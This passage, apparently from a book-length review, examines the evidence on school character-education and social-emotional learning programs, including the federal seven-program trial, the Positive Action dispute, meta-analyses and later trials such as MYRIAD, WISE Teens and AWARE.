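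Character activities in control schools make a benefit even harder to detect. At the middle of each range, 70 percent of program teachers and 28 percent of control teachers used such activities. If the activities improved conduct by 0.2 in the classes that had them, the difference between the two groups of schools would be only 0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08, which is smaller than the margin of error for all seven programs together. The calculation is crude, because a program teacher may have done far more than a control teacher who also answered yes. Still, the federal researchers could have missed a small benefit from each year of lessons, though they should have detected a large one.

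Mark Greenberg, who had studied PATHS, raised another difficulty. These programs go to every child in the school, and if 80 percent of children already have no behavior problems, there is little for the program to improve. If the other 20 percent improved by 0.5, which would be a good result, and the rest did not change, the average for all pupils would rise by only 0.1.

Ruby replied that the local research teams had agreed to the sample and the design in advance, and that two independent review teams had approved the analyses. The group could have chosen to study only high-risk children, but it expected the programs to have an overall effect. He asked why a school should give the programs to everyone if they help only a troubled minority. Bringing in social workers for the children who need them, he said, would be "a totally different intervention".

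Both men have a point. Greenberg explains how a useful program could produce a null result, but a school paying for 140 lessons a year for every child presumably wants the other 80 percent to benefit too. The subgroup results neither rule out effects on high-risk pupils nor show consistent benefits for them.

### The dispute over Positive Action

The research teams also ran their own evaluations, and some had more favorable results than the federal one. Fraser and Guo (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Social and Character Development Programs in Elementary Schools*, studied 841 children in the ten rural schools in the North Carolina trial of Making Choices. They reported better concentration, more helpful and cooperative behavior, and less use of friendships to hurt others, with effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.30. With only ten schools to assign, chance had produced groups whose pupils differed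 at the start in race, household structure, family income and parents' age. Fraser and Guo corrected for these differences statistically, but such corrections work only for measured differences.

The strongest challenge to the federal report came from Brian Flay, who led the Chicago team and is married to Carol Allred. He thought the report gave "a false sense of failure" and argued that effects take time to appear in poor neighborhoods with many risks. His team continued the trial after the federal evaluators had finished, until the pupils reached the end of eighth grade in 2010.

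*Problem Behavior and Urban, Low-Income Youth* (Lewis, Schure and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a trial in 14 schools, arranged in seven matched pairs. One school in each pair was randomly assigned to Positive Action. Effect sizes ranged from 0.26 to 0.68, all in the program's favor.

| Outcome | Who reported it | Program schools, start → end | Control schools, start → end | Reported benefit |
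|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pupils more accepting of aggression | Pupils | 31% → 48% | 27% → 60% | 0.68 |
| Kinds of bullying in the past two weeks | Pupils | 1.56 → 3.14 | 1.33 → 3.59 | 0.39 |
| Kinds of disruptive behavior in the past two weeks | Pupils | 0.99 → 2.09 | 0.78 → 2.44 | 0.50 |
| Kinds of violence, ever | Pupils | 0.78 at end | 1.34 at end | 0.54 |
| Kinds of bullying in the past month | Parents | 1.92 → 1.41 | 2.03 → 1.78 | 0.31 |
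| Kinds of conduct problem in the past month | Parents | 2.30 → 2.76 | 2.36 → 2.61 | 0.26 |
| Disciplinary referrals | School records | 43 → 73 | 73 → 137 | 0.58 |
| Suspensions | School records | 41 → 66 | 65 → 105 | 0.27 |

Pupils in both groups reported behaving worse as they grew older, but the decline was slower in the program schools. The program pupils had started out reporting slightly more bullying and disruption than the control pupils, so a better starting point can't explain why they ended up reporting less. This is the best evidence in the table for Positive Action.

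The school records should be the most trustworthy results because they come closest to measuring behavior, but the program schools already had far fewer referrals and suspensions at the start. Referrals then rose modestly less in the program schools (72 percent) than in the control schools (88 percent). Suspensions rose by 61 percent and 62 percent, so the program had essentially no proportional effect on them. The final gap between the groups mostly reflects the gap at the start.

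The parents' reports of conduct problems also provide little evidence that the programs worked. The effect was not statistically significant, and the averages in the table show slightly more problems in program schools at the end, though this may be a misprint.

Teachers also rated the pupils' bullying and conduct, and their ratings showed no effect. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the ratings were imprecise because each pupil had a series of teachers. That is plausible, but the evidence for an effect then comes mainly from pupils and parents, who knew which schools had the program. The program reduced bullying more among girls according to pupils, but more among boys according to parents. The researchers propose that parents may notice hitting more than exclusion, though such inconsistencies are also common when effects are partly noise.

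Families in these neighborhoods moved often. Of the 624 pupils in the original third-grade group, only 131 were still in the study at the end of eighth grade. The researchers sensibly followed schools and included the children who joined later, and they found no sign that different kinds of pupils had dropped out of the two groups. But the turnover weakens Flay's argument that the program needs years to work. If it does, the children who stayed for nearly six years should have gained more than those who stayed for one or two. The researchers found no evidence of this, though with so few schools the study could easily have missed such a difference.

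Longer follow-up can't fully explain the disagreement. Lewis, Holloway and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Positive Action in Elementary School*, analyzed five waves of data from the elementary grades and still reported benefits for behavior, emotional health, self-esteem and academic work. Mathematica had found no reliable benefit from any of the programs over the same grades.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the two research teams measured. Mathematica used the same 20 outcomes at every site. The Chicago team had many more measures, including questions about violence that it first asked in fifth grade. When it compared its two groups of schools at the start of the trial, 8 of 74 scales differed significantly, four in favor of each group, when chance should have produced about four in total. In a trial with 14 schools, then, significant differences can appear fairly easily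 without any program. The later results are less likely to be pure chance because nearly all of them favored Positive Action, but correlated outcomes could explain some of that agreement.

Flay's wife held a substantial financial interest in Positive Action, Inc., which supplied the program, training and technical support for the trial. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest, and their universities managed it under their own rules. A financial interest doesn't make a finding false, but it gives readers a reason to prefer outcomes that the researchers had little freedom to choose. The federal trial found no effects on those outcomes.

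Positive Action's supporters could also point to an earlier trial in Hawaii, where Snyder, Flay and colleagues randomized 20 schools in matched pairs and studied achievement, absence and discipline. The Chicago team cites it for reductions in violence, substance use and disciplinary referrals. When the federal results came out in 2010, the What Works Clearinghouse had approved a study from Hawaii that found better behavior and academic performance. But in 2023, after reviewing a later paper by Flay, *Replication of Effects of the "Positive Action" Program in Randomized Trials*, the clearinghouse decided that the Hawaii trial did not meet its standards because the paper had not shown that the groups of schools it compared were equivalent. Flay worked on both the Hawaii and Chicago trials, so a new trial by researchers with no connection to the program would be more useful than another analysis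 of the same schools.

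## Pooled results from hundreds of studies

The federal trial of seven school programs found no benefit, but researchers who average the results of many studies nearly always find one. This kind of averaging is known as meta-analysis. The researchers search for every study that meets their criteria, convert each result into an effect size, and calculate a mean in which the more precise studies count for more:

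mean effect = Σ(w × g) / Σw, where w = 1/(v + τ²)

Here g is one study's effect size and v is the square of its standard error (about half the 95 percent margin of error). τ² (tau squared) measures how much the true effect varies from one program to another. If every program had the same true effect, τ² would be zero and a large trial would dominate the mean. Most reviewers of school programs reasonably assume that true effects differ. But a positive τ² makes the weights more equal, because even a perfectly precise trial measures only the effects of the programs it tested.

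Suppose 20 small studies each find an effect of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.18, and one large trial finds 0.02 with a standard error of 0.055. If τ, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, is zero, the large trial gets about as much weight as 11 small studies and the pooled mean is 0.23. If τ is 0.2, the large trial gets less weight than two small studies and the mean rises to 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.44. Readers who saw only this second result would not guess that the largest trial had found almost no effect.

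This calculation is valid if the small studies are sound. But if they share a bias, adding more of them narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

### Character education programs

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies with 307,512 participants, covering research up to 2017. The average effect was g = 0.24 (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28). If scores follow a bell curve, that moves the average pupil from the 50th to the 59th percentile of the control group.

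An effect of this size on conduct would be well worth having. If 30 percent of control pupils would copy during a test, a shift of 0.24 in the tendency to copy would reduce that to about 22 percent. But the average covers much more than conduct, so it does not show that the programs reduce copying.

Programs of every length had significant effects on average, and single sessions had larger effects than longer programs. If more exposure to good examples did more good, longer programs should have had the larger effects. But there were few single-session studies, and it would be strange if an hour did more for a child's character than a year of lessons. Researchers who run a single session may also measure pupils soon afterwards, while the pupils still remember it.

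Mentoring programs also had larger effects. A mentor can be an exemplar but also gives a child time, attention and advice, so this result does not isolate the value of the example. Brown and colleagues found above-average effects in multiple assessments for three programs: Cognitive Problem-Solving, Strong Kids, and the moral dilemma discussions developed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In Kohlberg's method, pupils argue about cases in which values conflict, rather than listening to stories about honest characters.

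In their conference paper *Character Education Research*, Oldham and McLoughlin (2025) object that Brown's team defined character education as "any program intended to foster positive student development". That definition includes drug prevention, for example, so the 0.24 is an average across a much broader range of programs than those teaching honesty or kindness.

They also criticize an earlier review, Jeynes's *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship Between Character Education and Student Achievement* (2019), which pooled 52 studies and found that character education was associated with more integrity, compassion and self-discipline. Many of those studies compared a program with no program, so extra adult attention could account for some of the gain, as Narvaez pointed out about moral stories.

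### Skills, attitudes and conduct

The reviews of social and emotional learning are more useful for separating what pupils can do from what they actually do. Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of enhancing students' social and emotional learning*, pooled 213 studies from before 2008, with 270,034 pupils, and found an average effect of 0.30. They counted performance in a role-play, interview or other structured task as a skill, and a teacher's report that a child controlled her anger in daily life as social behavior.

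*The state of evidence for social and emotional learning* (Cipriano and colleagues, 2023) covered the next period, from 2008 to 2020, with 424 studies of 575,361 pupils in 53 countries. The average effect was 0.19 in the short term and 0.17 in the long term, according to *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools*. The breakdown by outcome in the table below comes from study notes, Knowt's *Universal School-Based SEL Meta-Analysis (2008-2020)*, so it is less certain than the other columns.

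*Promoting Positive Youth Development Through School-Based Social and Emotional Learning Interventions* (Taylor, Oberle and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 82 programs, limited to those whose evaluators measured pupils again at least six months after the program ended.

| Outcome | Durlak and colleagues, right after | Durlak and colleagues, later | Taylor and colleagues, right after | Taylor and colleagues, later | Cipriano and colleagues, right after |
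|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Attitudes | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Positive social behavior | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Fewer conduct problems | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In all five columns, skills improved more than conduct. In Durlak's review, the immediate effect on skills was more than twice the effect on social behavior, but the two numbers come from different sets of studies. Only 32 percent of the studies measured skills, even though every program aimed to teach them.

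The two rows on conduct rely heavily on reports from pupils, teachers and parents, though suspensions came from school records and some of the other evidence came from independent observers. Durlak's team found larger effects on social behavior when someone other than the pupil supplied the information, even though pupils might be expected to flatter themselves. That person was often a teacher, and in more than half the programs teachers had also taught the lessons.

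Reports also show little about why a child behaved well. *Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students' Prosocial Behavior* (2026), a meta-analysis in the *Review of Educational Research*, defines prosocial behavior as voluntary behavior intended to benefit others. A child who shares her crayons only because the teacher is watching might not meet that definition. A teacher rating how well that child gets along with others would have trouble telling why she shared.

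In Durlak's review, the effects on skills, attitudes and conduct were all smaller at the later measurement. Only 33 of the 213 studies had followed pupils for six months or more, and only eight of these had measured skills. More surprisingly, Taylor's team found that the effects on social behavior and conduct problems were too small to be statistically significant right after the programs ended, but about twice as large at the later measurement.

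Perhaps children need time to turn a skill into a habit. Brian Flay similarly argued that Positive Action needed years to work. In Taylor's review, programs with larger immediate gains in skills also had larger later effects on a combined measure of behavior, grades, distress and drug use. Immediate gains in attitudes did not reliably predict later effects. This fits the idea that children benefit more from learning how to do something than from coming to approve of it. However, the researchers compared different programs, and a team that teaches skills well may do other things well too.

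The immediate and later averages may differ only because they came from partly different studies, and their confidence intervals overlap. Journals may also be more willing to publish a long follow-up that finds an effect. All but one of the 82 programs in the review came from published reports.

Taylor's team separately listed a few outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion of a pupil, such as arrests. One study found a sizeable reduction in arrests after about two years (an effect of 0.37), while another found essentially no difference after 15 years (−0.04). A skeptical school board would want to see outcomes like these, but researchers rarely collect them.

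The best-known figure from Durlak's review is probably an 11-percentile-point gain in academic achievement. It comes from 35 studies that used grades or test scores from school records. That makes it more objective than most of the results on conduct, but a pupil can get better grades without becoming more honest.

### Reviews with stricter standards

Federal reviewers examined 93 studies of 41 programs for the What Works Clearinghouse's *Character Education* (2007) and accepted only 18 studies, covering 13 programs. Two programs earned the top rating, "positive," in any area. Positive Action earned it for academic achievement and was the only program to earn it for behavior. Too Good for Drugs and Violence earned it for knowledge, attitudes and values.

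*Proof of Positive Effect Found for Only a Few Character Programs* (Viadero, 2007) reports that seven other programs received the lower rating of "potentially positive". The Clearinghouse left 28 programs unrated, including Love in a Big World, because nobody had tested them well enough for it to judge their effects.

One study of the Heartwood Ethics Curriculum, which uses literature to teach values, met the reviewers' standards, and they found no discernible effects. "We had good findings when nobody did research," its founder, Eleanor Childs, told Viadero. She also said that posters and a new value every week would reach children's heads, but she did not know how to reach their hearts or measure that.

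Marvin Berkowitz, a professor of character education, had identified 33 promising programs in a review two years earlier. He called the Clearinghouse's standards scientifically fair, but said that rigorous research is difficult in schools and that people must also look for evidence in other ways. He later became one of Brown's co-authors.

The Clearinghouse's verdict sounds much bleaker than Brown's, but its numbers are similar. It calculated that the average pupil's behavior improved by 19, 18, 16, 10, 8, 8, 8, 2 and 0 percentile points in nine programs. These gains average about 10 points, which corresponds to an effect size of 0.25, almost the same as Brown's 0.24. Most of the gains came from one or two small studies each, so the Clearinghouse could not confirm them individually. Averaging makes the overall result look secure, but it cannot correct errors the studies share.

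There may be many such errors. Oldham and McLoughlin searched two databases for the exact phrase "character education" and examined 981 articles. Among the quantitative studies, 72 percent did not use a valid measure. They counted a study's measures as valid if at least half had undergone factor analysis, which checks whether answers to questions meant to measure the same thing are correlated. This is a modest requirement, because a questionnaire on honesty could meet it even if the pupils who filled it in were lying.

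They also report that 70 percent of the studies that tested a program did not randomize, but that figure covers only studies with a control group. Of the 103 studies that tested a program, 60 had a control group, and 42 of those 60 did not assign pupils or classes at random. Among all 103 studies, 83 percent lacked random assignment. Only seven gave a comparison group another activity, so in nearly all of the studies attention alone could have produced some of the benefit.

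These figures describe the field as a whole better than the studies included in the meta-analyses. Brown's team required a control group and enough information to calculate an effect size, which would have excluded many of the worst studies. In Durlak's review, 47 percent of the studies used random assignment, and according to the Knowt notes, 56 percent of those in Cipriano's did.

Even programs that meet demanding standards often have mixed results. *Social Emotional Learning in Middle School* (Rosen, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) examined 11 programs that at least one major rating body had approved. Pupils in one, the Teen Outreach Program, reported fewer failing grades and skipped fewer classes than control pupils, but the two groups did not differ in their sense of belonging, emotional or behavioral engagement, confidence in their academic ability or sense of civic duty.

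### Why the averages look better than the federal trial

Publication bias may well have inflated the pooled results. Researchers and journals may lose interest in studies that find no effect, so reviews of the published research miss them. Suppose a program's true effect is 0.10 and many teams test it, each with a standard error of 0.2. If every statistically significant benefit is published but only one in five of the other results is, the average published effect will be about 0.19, nearly double the true effect.

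Reviewers look for missing studies by plotting each result against its precision. Chance should scatter the results of small studies evenly above and below the average. If low results are missing, a method called trim and fill temporarily removes the unmatched high ones, recalculates the average, and adds mirror images of the removed studies on the low side. Durlak's team found that this reduced most averages only slightly. The largest change was in skills, where the effect for programs that used all the recommended teaching methods fell from 0.69 to 0.45.

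Taylor's team estimated that between 3 and 14 studies were missing for each outcome, but all the later effects stayed significant after the correction. Brown's average also fell but remained positive. Publication bias therefore probably inflated the averages but doesn't seem to account for them entirely. Trim and fill adjusts for missing studies but can't detect results left out of published ones. A team that measures ten outcomes and reports only the best three can distort the average even if every study is published.

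The evidence that weak designs inflated the effects is less clear than the field's poor methods would suggest. Durlak and colleagues tested whether twelve features of the studies, including randomization, affected each of six outcomes. Only four of the 72 tests were significant, about what chance would produce, and randomized studies did not have reliably smaller effects. However, randomization makes comparisons between groups fairer but doesn't stop people from giving flattering answers on questionnaires.

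Newer reviews tend to find smaller effects. *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China* contrasts earlier averages of 0.53 to 0.70 with later ones of 0.22, and of 0.17 across 12 high-quality programs. Better research is one plausible reason. Another is that control schools now teach many of the same things, which would shrink the difference between groups even if the lessons worked as well as before. The published averages can't separate these explanations.

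There is better evidence that the choice of outcome matters. Programs get their best results on tasks that resemble the lessons. When outsiders such as university researchers taught the classes, the effect on skills was 0.87, but the effect on social behavior was 0.23 and not statistically significant. A pupil who has spent a term naming the feelings of people in photographs will probably do well on a test of the same skill. She has learned something, but it may have little effect on how she treats other pupils in the lunch line.

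None of these reviews shows how much the involvement of program developers affects the results. It was not among Durlak's twelve features or the 21 that Taylor and colleagues tested. Durlak's pool includes Carol Allred's 1984 evaluation of Positive Action, the program she created. Roger Weissberg, who co-wrote both reviews, had an interest too, since he worked at CASEL, which promotes SEL. These ties don't show that the results are wrong. But American school districts spent about $765 million on SEL programs in 2020–21, Rosen and colleagues report, so it would be useful to know whether independent evaluators get the same results as developers.

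Some programs may be better than others. In Durlak's review, chance does not explain 91 percent of the variation between studies. The width of the confidence interval implies that true effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 around the average of 0.30. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one program in nine did nothing or made pupils worse.

When Durlak's team analyzed each kind of outcome separately, that share fell to 65 percent for skills, 32 percent for positive social behavior, and between 0 and 6 percent for the other four. The figure for conduct problems was zero, which is hard to believe. If the 112 studies of conduct problems had all estimated the same effect, a confidence interval as wide as theirs would imply a total of about 3,600 pupils, or 32 per study. The average study in the review had more than 1,200. The effects on conduct therefore probably varied, though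 some of the variation could come from how researchers ran the studies.

Durlak and colleagues favor teaching method as the explanation for the differences. They asked whether each program taught skills in a connected sequence, had pupils practice actively, set aside time for the skills and had explicit goals. Programs that did all four had an average effect of 0.28 on social behavior, compared with 0.02 for the others. Only 13 studies were in the second group, so the difference is at the edge of statistical significance. The result is consistent with Aristotle's view that people learn by doing, but it does not show what happens when pupils only listen, because a program could land in the second group by missing any one of the four criteria.

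How well a program was delivered also seemed to matter. The effect on social behavior was 0.31 where evaluators monitored a program and reported no problems, and 0.01 where they reported problems. This comparison may overstate the importance of delivery, because researchers with disappointing results have a good reason to look for something that went wrong. In the federal trial, schools that followed their programs closely did no better than the rest. *What we Know, and What we Need to Find out*, a review of SEL meta-analyses, finds consistent benefits but little agreement about the conditions under which programs work best.

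The gap between the averages and the federal trial is also smaller than it first appears. Cipriano's review estimates the effect on conduct at about 0.17. Because many control teachers in the federal trial also used character activities, an effect of that size would have produced a difference of only about 0.07 between the groups, too small for the trial to detect reliably. The null result is therefore compatible with either a small benefit or none.

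This dilution does not explain why the federal researchers missed an effect as large as Durlak's 0.57 on skills. Even diluted, that effect would have produced a difference of about 0.24, which they should have detected. But they asked the same questions at every site, whichever program a school used, so pupils could not do well just because the questions matched their lessons.

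## Later large trials with null, harmful and positive results

An average effect near 0.2 could hide some programs that help a lot and others that leave pupils worse off. Large trials published since 2018 include apparent examples of both. Three of them tested lessons on mindfulness, emotions or mental health. These lessons were designed to teach emotional skills and knowledge rather than virtues such as honesty or generosity, but like most character lessons, they gave the same material to whole classes, whether or not the pupils wanted it. Three other trials tested whether new school rules, a curriculum on seeing other points of view, or a mentor could change how children dealt with other people.

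### Mindfulness lessons

Mindfulness means noticing one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings with curiosity and kindness. The MYRIAD trial (My Resilience in Adolescence) tested whether teaching it to all pupils in early secondary school would protect their mental health. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 85 UK schools to teach ten mindfulness lessons or to continue with their usual social and emotional teaching. One school withdrew, leaving 84 schools and 8,376 pupils with an average age of 12.

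At the one-year follow-up, pupils answered questionnaires on depression, on social, emotional and behavioral difficulties, and on well-being. The two groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations on depression and 0.02 on the other two measures, with margins of error of about 0.05. These results rule out a benefit of even 0.1 standard deviations on any of the three. The control schools already taught social and emotional skills, which made a benefit harder to show. Still, about half of the classes received the mindfulness lessons in addition to that teaching, with no measurable added benefit.

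The ten lessons encouraged a kind attitude but did not make pupils any kinder, by their own account or their teachers'. In the questionnaires, both groups of pupils rated their own considerate and helpful behavior at an average of 7.4 on a ten-point scale, and teachers' ratings of the two groups were almost identical. The groups also did not differ reliably in conduct problems, drinking or drug use.

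Poor delivery doesn't explain MYRIAD's results. Pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average, and observers found that teachers covered 83 percent of the curriculum. But pupils hardly practiced at home, averaging 1.2 during the course and 0.8 afterwards on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (almost every day). Right after the lessons, they scored slightly lower on mindfulness than control pupils did. They had therefore sat through the material without acquiring the skill that was supposed to affect their conduct. MYRIAD is strong evidence against these lessons but much weaker evidence about how mindfulness would affect pupils who had learned it.

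The trial also produced hints of harm. It measured 31 outcomes at each of two follow-ups. Six results were statistically significant, and all six went against the program. For example, pupils reported more hyperactivity both times, and teachers noticed more emotional symptoms after a year. In 62 independent tests, chance alone would produce six or more significant harmful results only about 0.5 percent of the time. These tests overlapped, since one outcome appears twice and two others come from the same anxiety questionnaire, so the real probability is higher. The differences were also small, about 0.08 standard deviations for hyperactivity.

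Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, found a larger difference among pupils already at high risk of mental health problems. After a year, those who took the lessons scored 1.5 points (about 0.12 standard deviations) worse on the depression questionnaire than similar pupils in control schools. But the researchers had run many exploratory tests, and they acknowledged that they had no more significant findings than chance would produce.

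Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) reported in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that the small harms had disappeared by the two-year follow-up and that there was little sign of a delayed benefit. Pupils in the larger of the trial's two cohorts reported slightly better well-being, by about 0.1 standard deviations, but the pandemic had disrupted data collection and only 42 percent of them took part. The difference was not significant when the researchers analysed only the answers they had collected, without estimates for missing pupils.

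### Emotion-regulation lessons in Sydney

WISE Teens is an adaptation for ordinary classrooms of dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment first developed for people with borderline personality disorder. Its eight weekly lessons cover mindfulness, tolerating distress, regulating emotions and dealing with other people, so each topic gets only two lessons. The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Building Resilience in Adolescence*, describes the course as a cut-down version of a 30-lesson program.

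Harvey, White and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention*, compared 563 pupils who took the WISE Teens lessons with 508 who had their usual classes. Immediately afterwards, the WISE Teens pupils reported worse depression (by 0.22 standard deviations) and anxiety (0.28) than the control group. Hedrih (2023), in *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs*, reports that depression worsened significantly in 13 percent of the WISE Teens pupils and 7 percent of the control group. Most differences had faded six months later, but the WISE Teens pupils still described poorer relationships with their mothers (0.16) and fathers (0.17).

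This study was much weaker than MYRIAD, though its results look more alarming. The researchers had wanted a randomized trial but gave up the idea because of school timetables. Instead, each of four schools gave the lessons to either its eighth or its ninth grade and used the other as the control. Any other difference between the grades, such as hard exams or a falling-out in one of them, could have affected the comparison. The researchers adjusted for age, but the US Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *WISE Teens* (2024) gave the study a low rating because it had not shown that the groups were equivalent at the start.

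The results are also less precise than they appear. The published margin of error for depression is about 0.13, close to the 0.12 expected for 1,071 unrelated pupils. But the pupils came from only eight year groups. If differences between year groups accounted for just 1 percent of the variation in scores, the margin would be about 0.18. The effect on depression would then be barely significant, and the effects on family relationships, which are already close to the threshold for significance, would no longer be significant.

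### Lessons about mental health in England

Education for Wellbeing, a research program that England's education ministry funded from 2018 to 2024, was larger than either of these studies. It consisted of two randomized trials of five programs and included 47,625 pupils in 513 schools, according to the Department for Education's *Education for Wellbeing*. The trial most relevant to harm is AWARE, which tested lessons about mental health. Its sample was 12,166 pupils in 153 secondary schools, according to Education Business' *Mental health interventions examined in English schools*.

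AWARE tested two programs that had done well in other countries. Youth Aware of Mental Health aims to improve pupils' understanding of mental health, and The Guide explains common mental disorders. The ministry published the results in 2025 in *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions*. According to the summary in *Avoiding erroneous decisions* (Bonell, Rose-Clarke and colleagues, 2026), both programs increased pupils' risk of emotional difficulties a year later, and The Guide also lowered their satisfaction with life.

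This is better evidence of harm than MYRIAD or WISE Teens provides. The researchers assigned schools at random, the harm appeared among pupils as a whole rather than in a subgroup, and it was still present after a year. Bonell and colleagues, including Jess Deighton, who led the work on AWARE, take this evidence seriously even though their article defends universal programs.

### How lessons might do harm

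In *Scoping review*, Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for harm in controlled trials of school programs based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They found at least one negative outcome for 10 of 112 programs. In *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions*, Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews (2025) stress that the figure was 5 of 15 among the high-quality trials.

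Bonell and colleagues reply that the overall rate is close to what false positives alone would produce. They don't account for how many outcomes each trial measures, but doing so strengthens their case. By the same calculation as for the federal trial of seven school programs, a program with no effect has a 33 percent chance of showing at least one significant harm across 16 independent outcomes. That matches the share of high-quality trials with a negative result, and MYRIAD had 31 outcomes. Counting the trials with any negative result therefore can't show whether the lessons did harm. It is more useful to ask whether particular harms recur and whether anyone has shown how they arise.

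Perhaps pupils felt no worse but had learned to recognize and admit their distress. The apparent harm would then be a change in reporting, and a fairly welcome one. This explanation fits studies like WISE Teens, where pupils reported all the outcomes themselves, better than it fits MYRIAD, where teachers also saw slightly more emotional symptoms. The MYRIAD teachers knew whether their school had the lessons, though, and pupils who talk more openly about their feelings may seem more troubled.

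Another possibility is that the lessons taught pupils to notice unpleasant feelings without teaching them well enough how to cope. Pupils might then ruminate on their distress, alone or with friends. The result for high-risk pupils in MYRIAD is consistent with this, and some pupils in that trial complained that the lessons made them notice difficult thoughts, but this evidence is indirect. Foulkes and colleagues say that the explanations proposed so far rest on theory and interviews, and that nobody has tested them as causes of harm in a trial.

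Foulkes and Andrews have also proposed a "prevalence inflation" hypothesis about lessons that raise awareness of mental illness. A pupil who learns the symptoms of an anxiety disorder may decide that her nerves before a presentation are one of them. She then avoids presentations, never finds out that she can manage them, and becomes more anxious. AWARE is the best support for this idea because its lessons did explain mental health problems, but a rise in emotional difficulties does not show that pupils relabeled ordinary worries or began avoiding things.

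The evidence on family relations is the weakest, because the finding comes from one non-randomized study that didn't ask the parents. Some researchers suggest that lessons about one's own emotions make pupils more self-absorbed, which hurts their parents and friends. WISE Teens also taught pupils to ask for what they want and to say no, which could plausibly lead to more arguments at home. MYRIAD's lessons also directed pupils' attention inward, but the trial found no decline in considerate behavior.

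Part of the problem may be the classroom setting. Talking about feelings in front of classmates could embarrass pupils who don't feel safe there, and those who are struggling may compare themselves with others who seem to be coping. This would affect lessons on almost any personal subject, including honesty or kindness. But rumination seems a particular risk of lessons about distress, so a term of stories about courage would not necessarily make pupils anxious.

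### New rules in English secondary schools

Learning Together tried to reduce bullying by changing how a school runs. *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories* describes its parts. Each school surveyed its pupils about aggression and bullying, and a group of staff and pupils used the answers to set priorities and revise the school's rules. Staff trained in restorative practice, in which the people involved in a conflict talk about the harm and how to repair it. Pupils also had lessons in social and emotional skills.

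The trial ran from 2014 to 2017 in 40 state schools in southern England, half of which received the program. At the start, nearly a third of the 6,667 pupils surveyed, aged 11 and 12, said they had been bullied in the past few months. The main results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2018. After three years, pupils in the program schools reported slightly less bullying, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, but aggression did not differ reliably between the groups.

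*Broader impacts of an intervention to transform school environments on student behaviour*, a later analysis of other outcomes, reports less cyberbullying, aggressive behavior, truancy and e-cigarette use in the program schools, and fewer pupils going through disciplinary procedures. This broad pattern is encouraging, but the researchers chose these analyses after the main trial, and the findings on aggression fit poorly with the original null result. Pupils reported all of these outcomes themselves, and they knew that their school was campaigning against bullying. The last survey took place as the three-year program ended, so it can't show whether the improvement outlasted the outside support.

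### Perspective-taking and mentoring

Two experiments with younger children relied less on questionnaires. *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools* (Alan, Baysan and colleagues, 2021) tested a curriculum in Turkish elementary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. The curriculum gave children practice in perspective-taking, or seeing a situation as someone else would. The researchers chose at random which schools would use it.

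Violence and victimization on school grounds fell significantly, and more friendships formed between Turkish and Syrian children. Alan and colleagues also gave children tasks with real rewards, such as deciding how much to give up for another child's benefit. Children in the program trusted one another more, returned more of what others entrusted to them, and gave more away.

Like Hartshorne and May's pencil cases, these measures test behavior. It is hard for children to do well on them by repeating what a teacher said, because being generous means giving something up. Children in the program were also more generous to anonymous pupils at other schools, which suggests that the effect extended to some extent beyond their own classroom. Children may still guess what the adults hope to see, but the drop in violence makes it less likely that the program only taught them how to behave in a researcher's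 game. The published results cover only the school year of the program, so they do not show how long the change lasted.

The German experiment followed children for longer. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) offered randomly chosen elementary school children a mentor for one year. The mentors, mostly university students, met the children regularly for ordinary activities such as cooking or going to the playground, and did not teach a course in morality.

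The researchers measured prosociality, or general concern for others, by combining children's choices in sharing tasks with questions about trust and mothers' reports of everyday behavior. The mentored children scored significantly higher than the control group, and the difference persisted at a two-year follow-up. Mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, which may have biased their reports, but the sharing tasks did not depend on their opinions.

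Kosse and colleagues also found that children were more prosocial when their mothers spent more time interacting with them and held more prosocial attitudes. Those are only correlations, but together with the experiment they suggest that children learn concern for others partly from the people they spend time with. As in the mentoring programs that Brown and colleagues reviewed, the mentor's example and her attention may both have helped. An experiment that gave some children an equally attentive tutor could help separate the effects of example and attention.

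### Content, practice and relationships

It is tempting to conclude that lessons fail while practice and relationships succeed. At first sight the six studies support this.

| Study | Pupils | What the program added | Last measurement | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYRIAD | Aged 11 to 14 | Ten mindfulness lessons | Two years | Little or no difference |
| WISE Teens | Aged 13 to 14 | Eight lessons on emotions and relationships | Six months after the lessons | Poorer relations with parents |
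| AWARE | Secondary school | Lessons on mental health | One year | More emotional difficulties |
| Learning Together | Aged 11 to 12 at the start | New rules, restorative practice and lessons | Three years, as the program ended | Slightly less bullying |
| Turkish curriculum | Elementary school | Practice in perspective-taking | End of the school year | Less violence, more trust and giving |
| German mentoring | Elementary school | A mentor for one year | Two-year follow-up | More concern for others |

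But the Turkish program was itself a curriculum that teachers taught in class. Its success shows that lessons can change conduct, at least when children practice something that directly helps them get along with their classmates. Learning Together also included lessons, and its researchers can't say how much the new rules contributed. Only the mentoring experiment had no curriculum.

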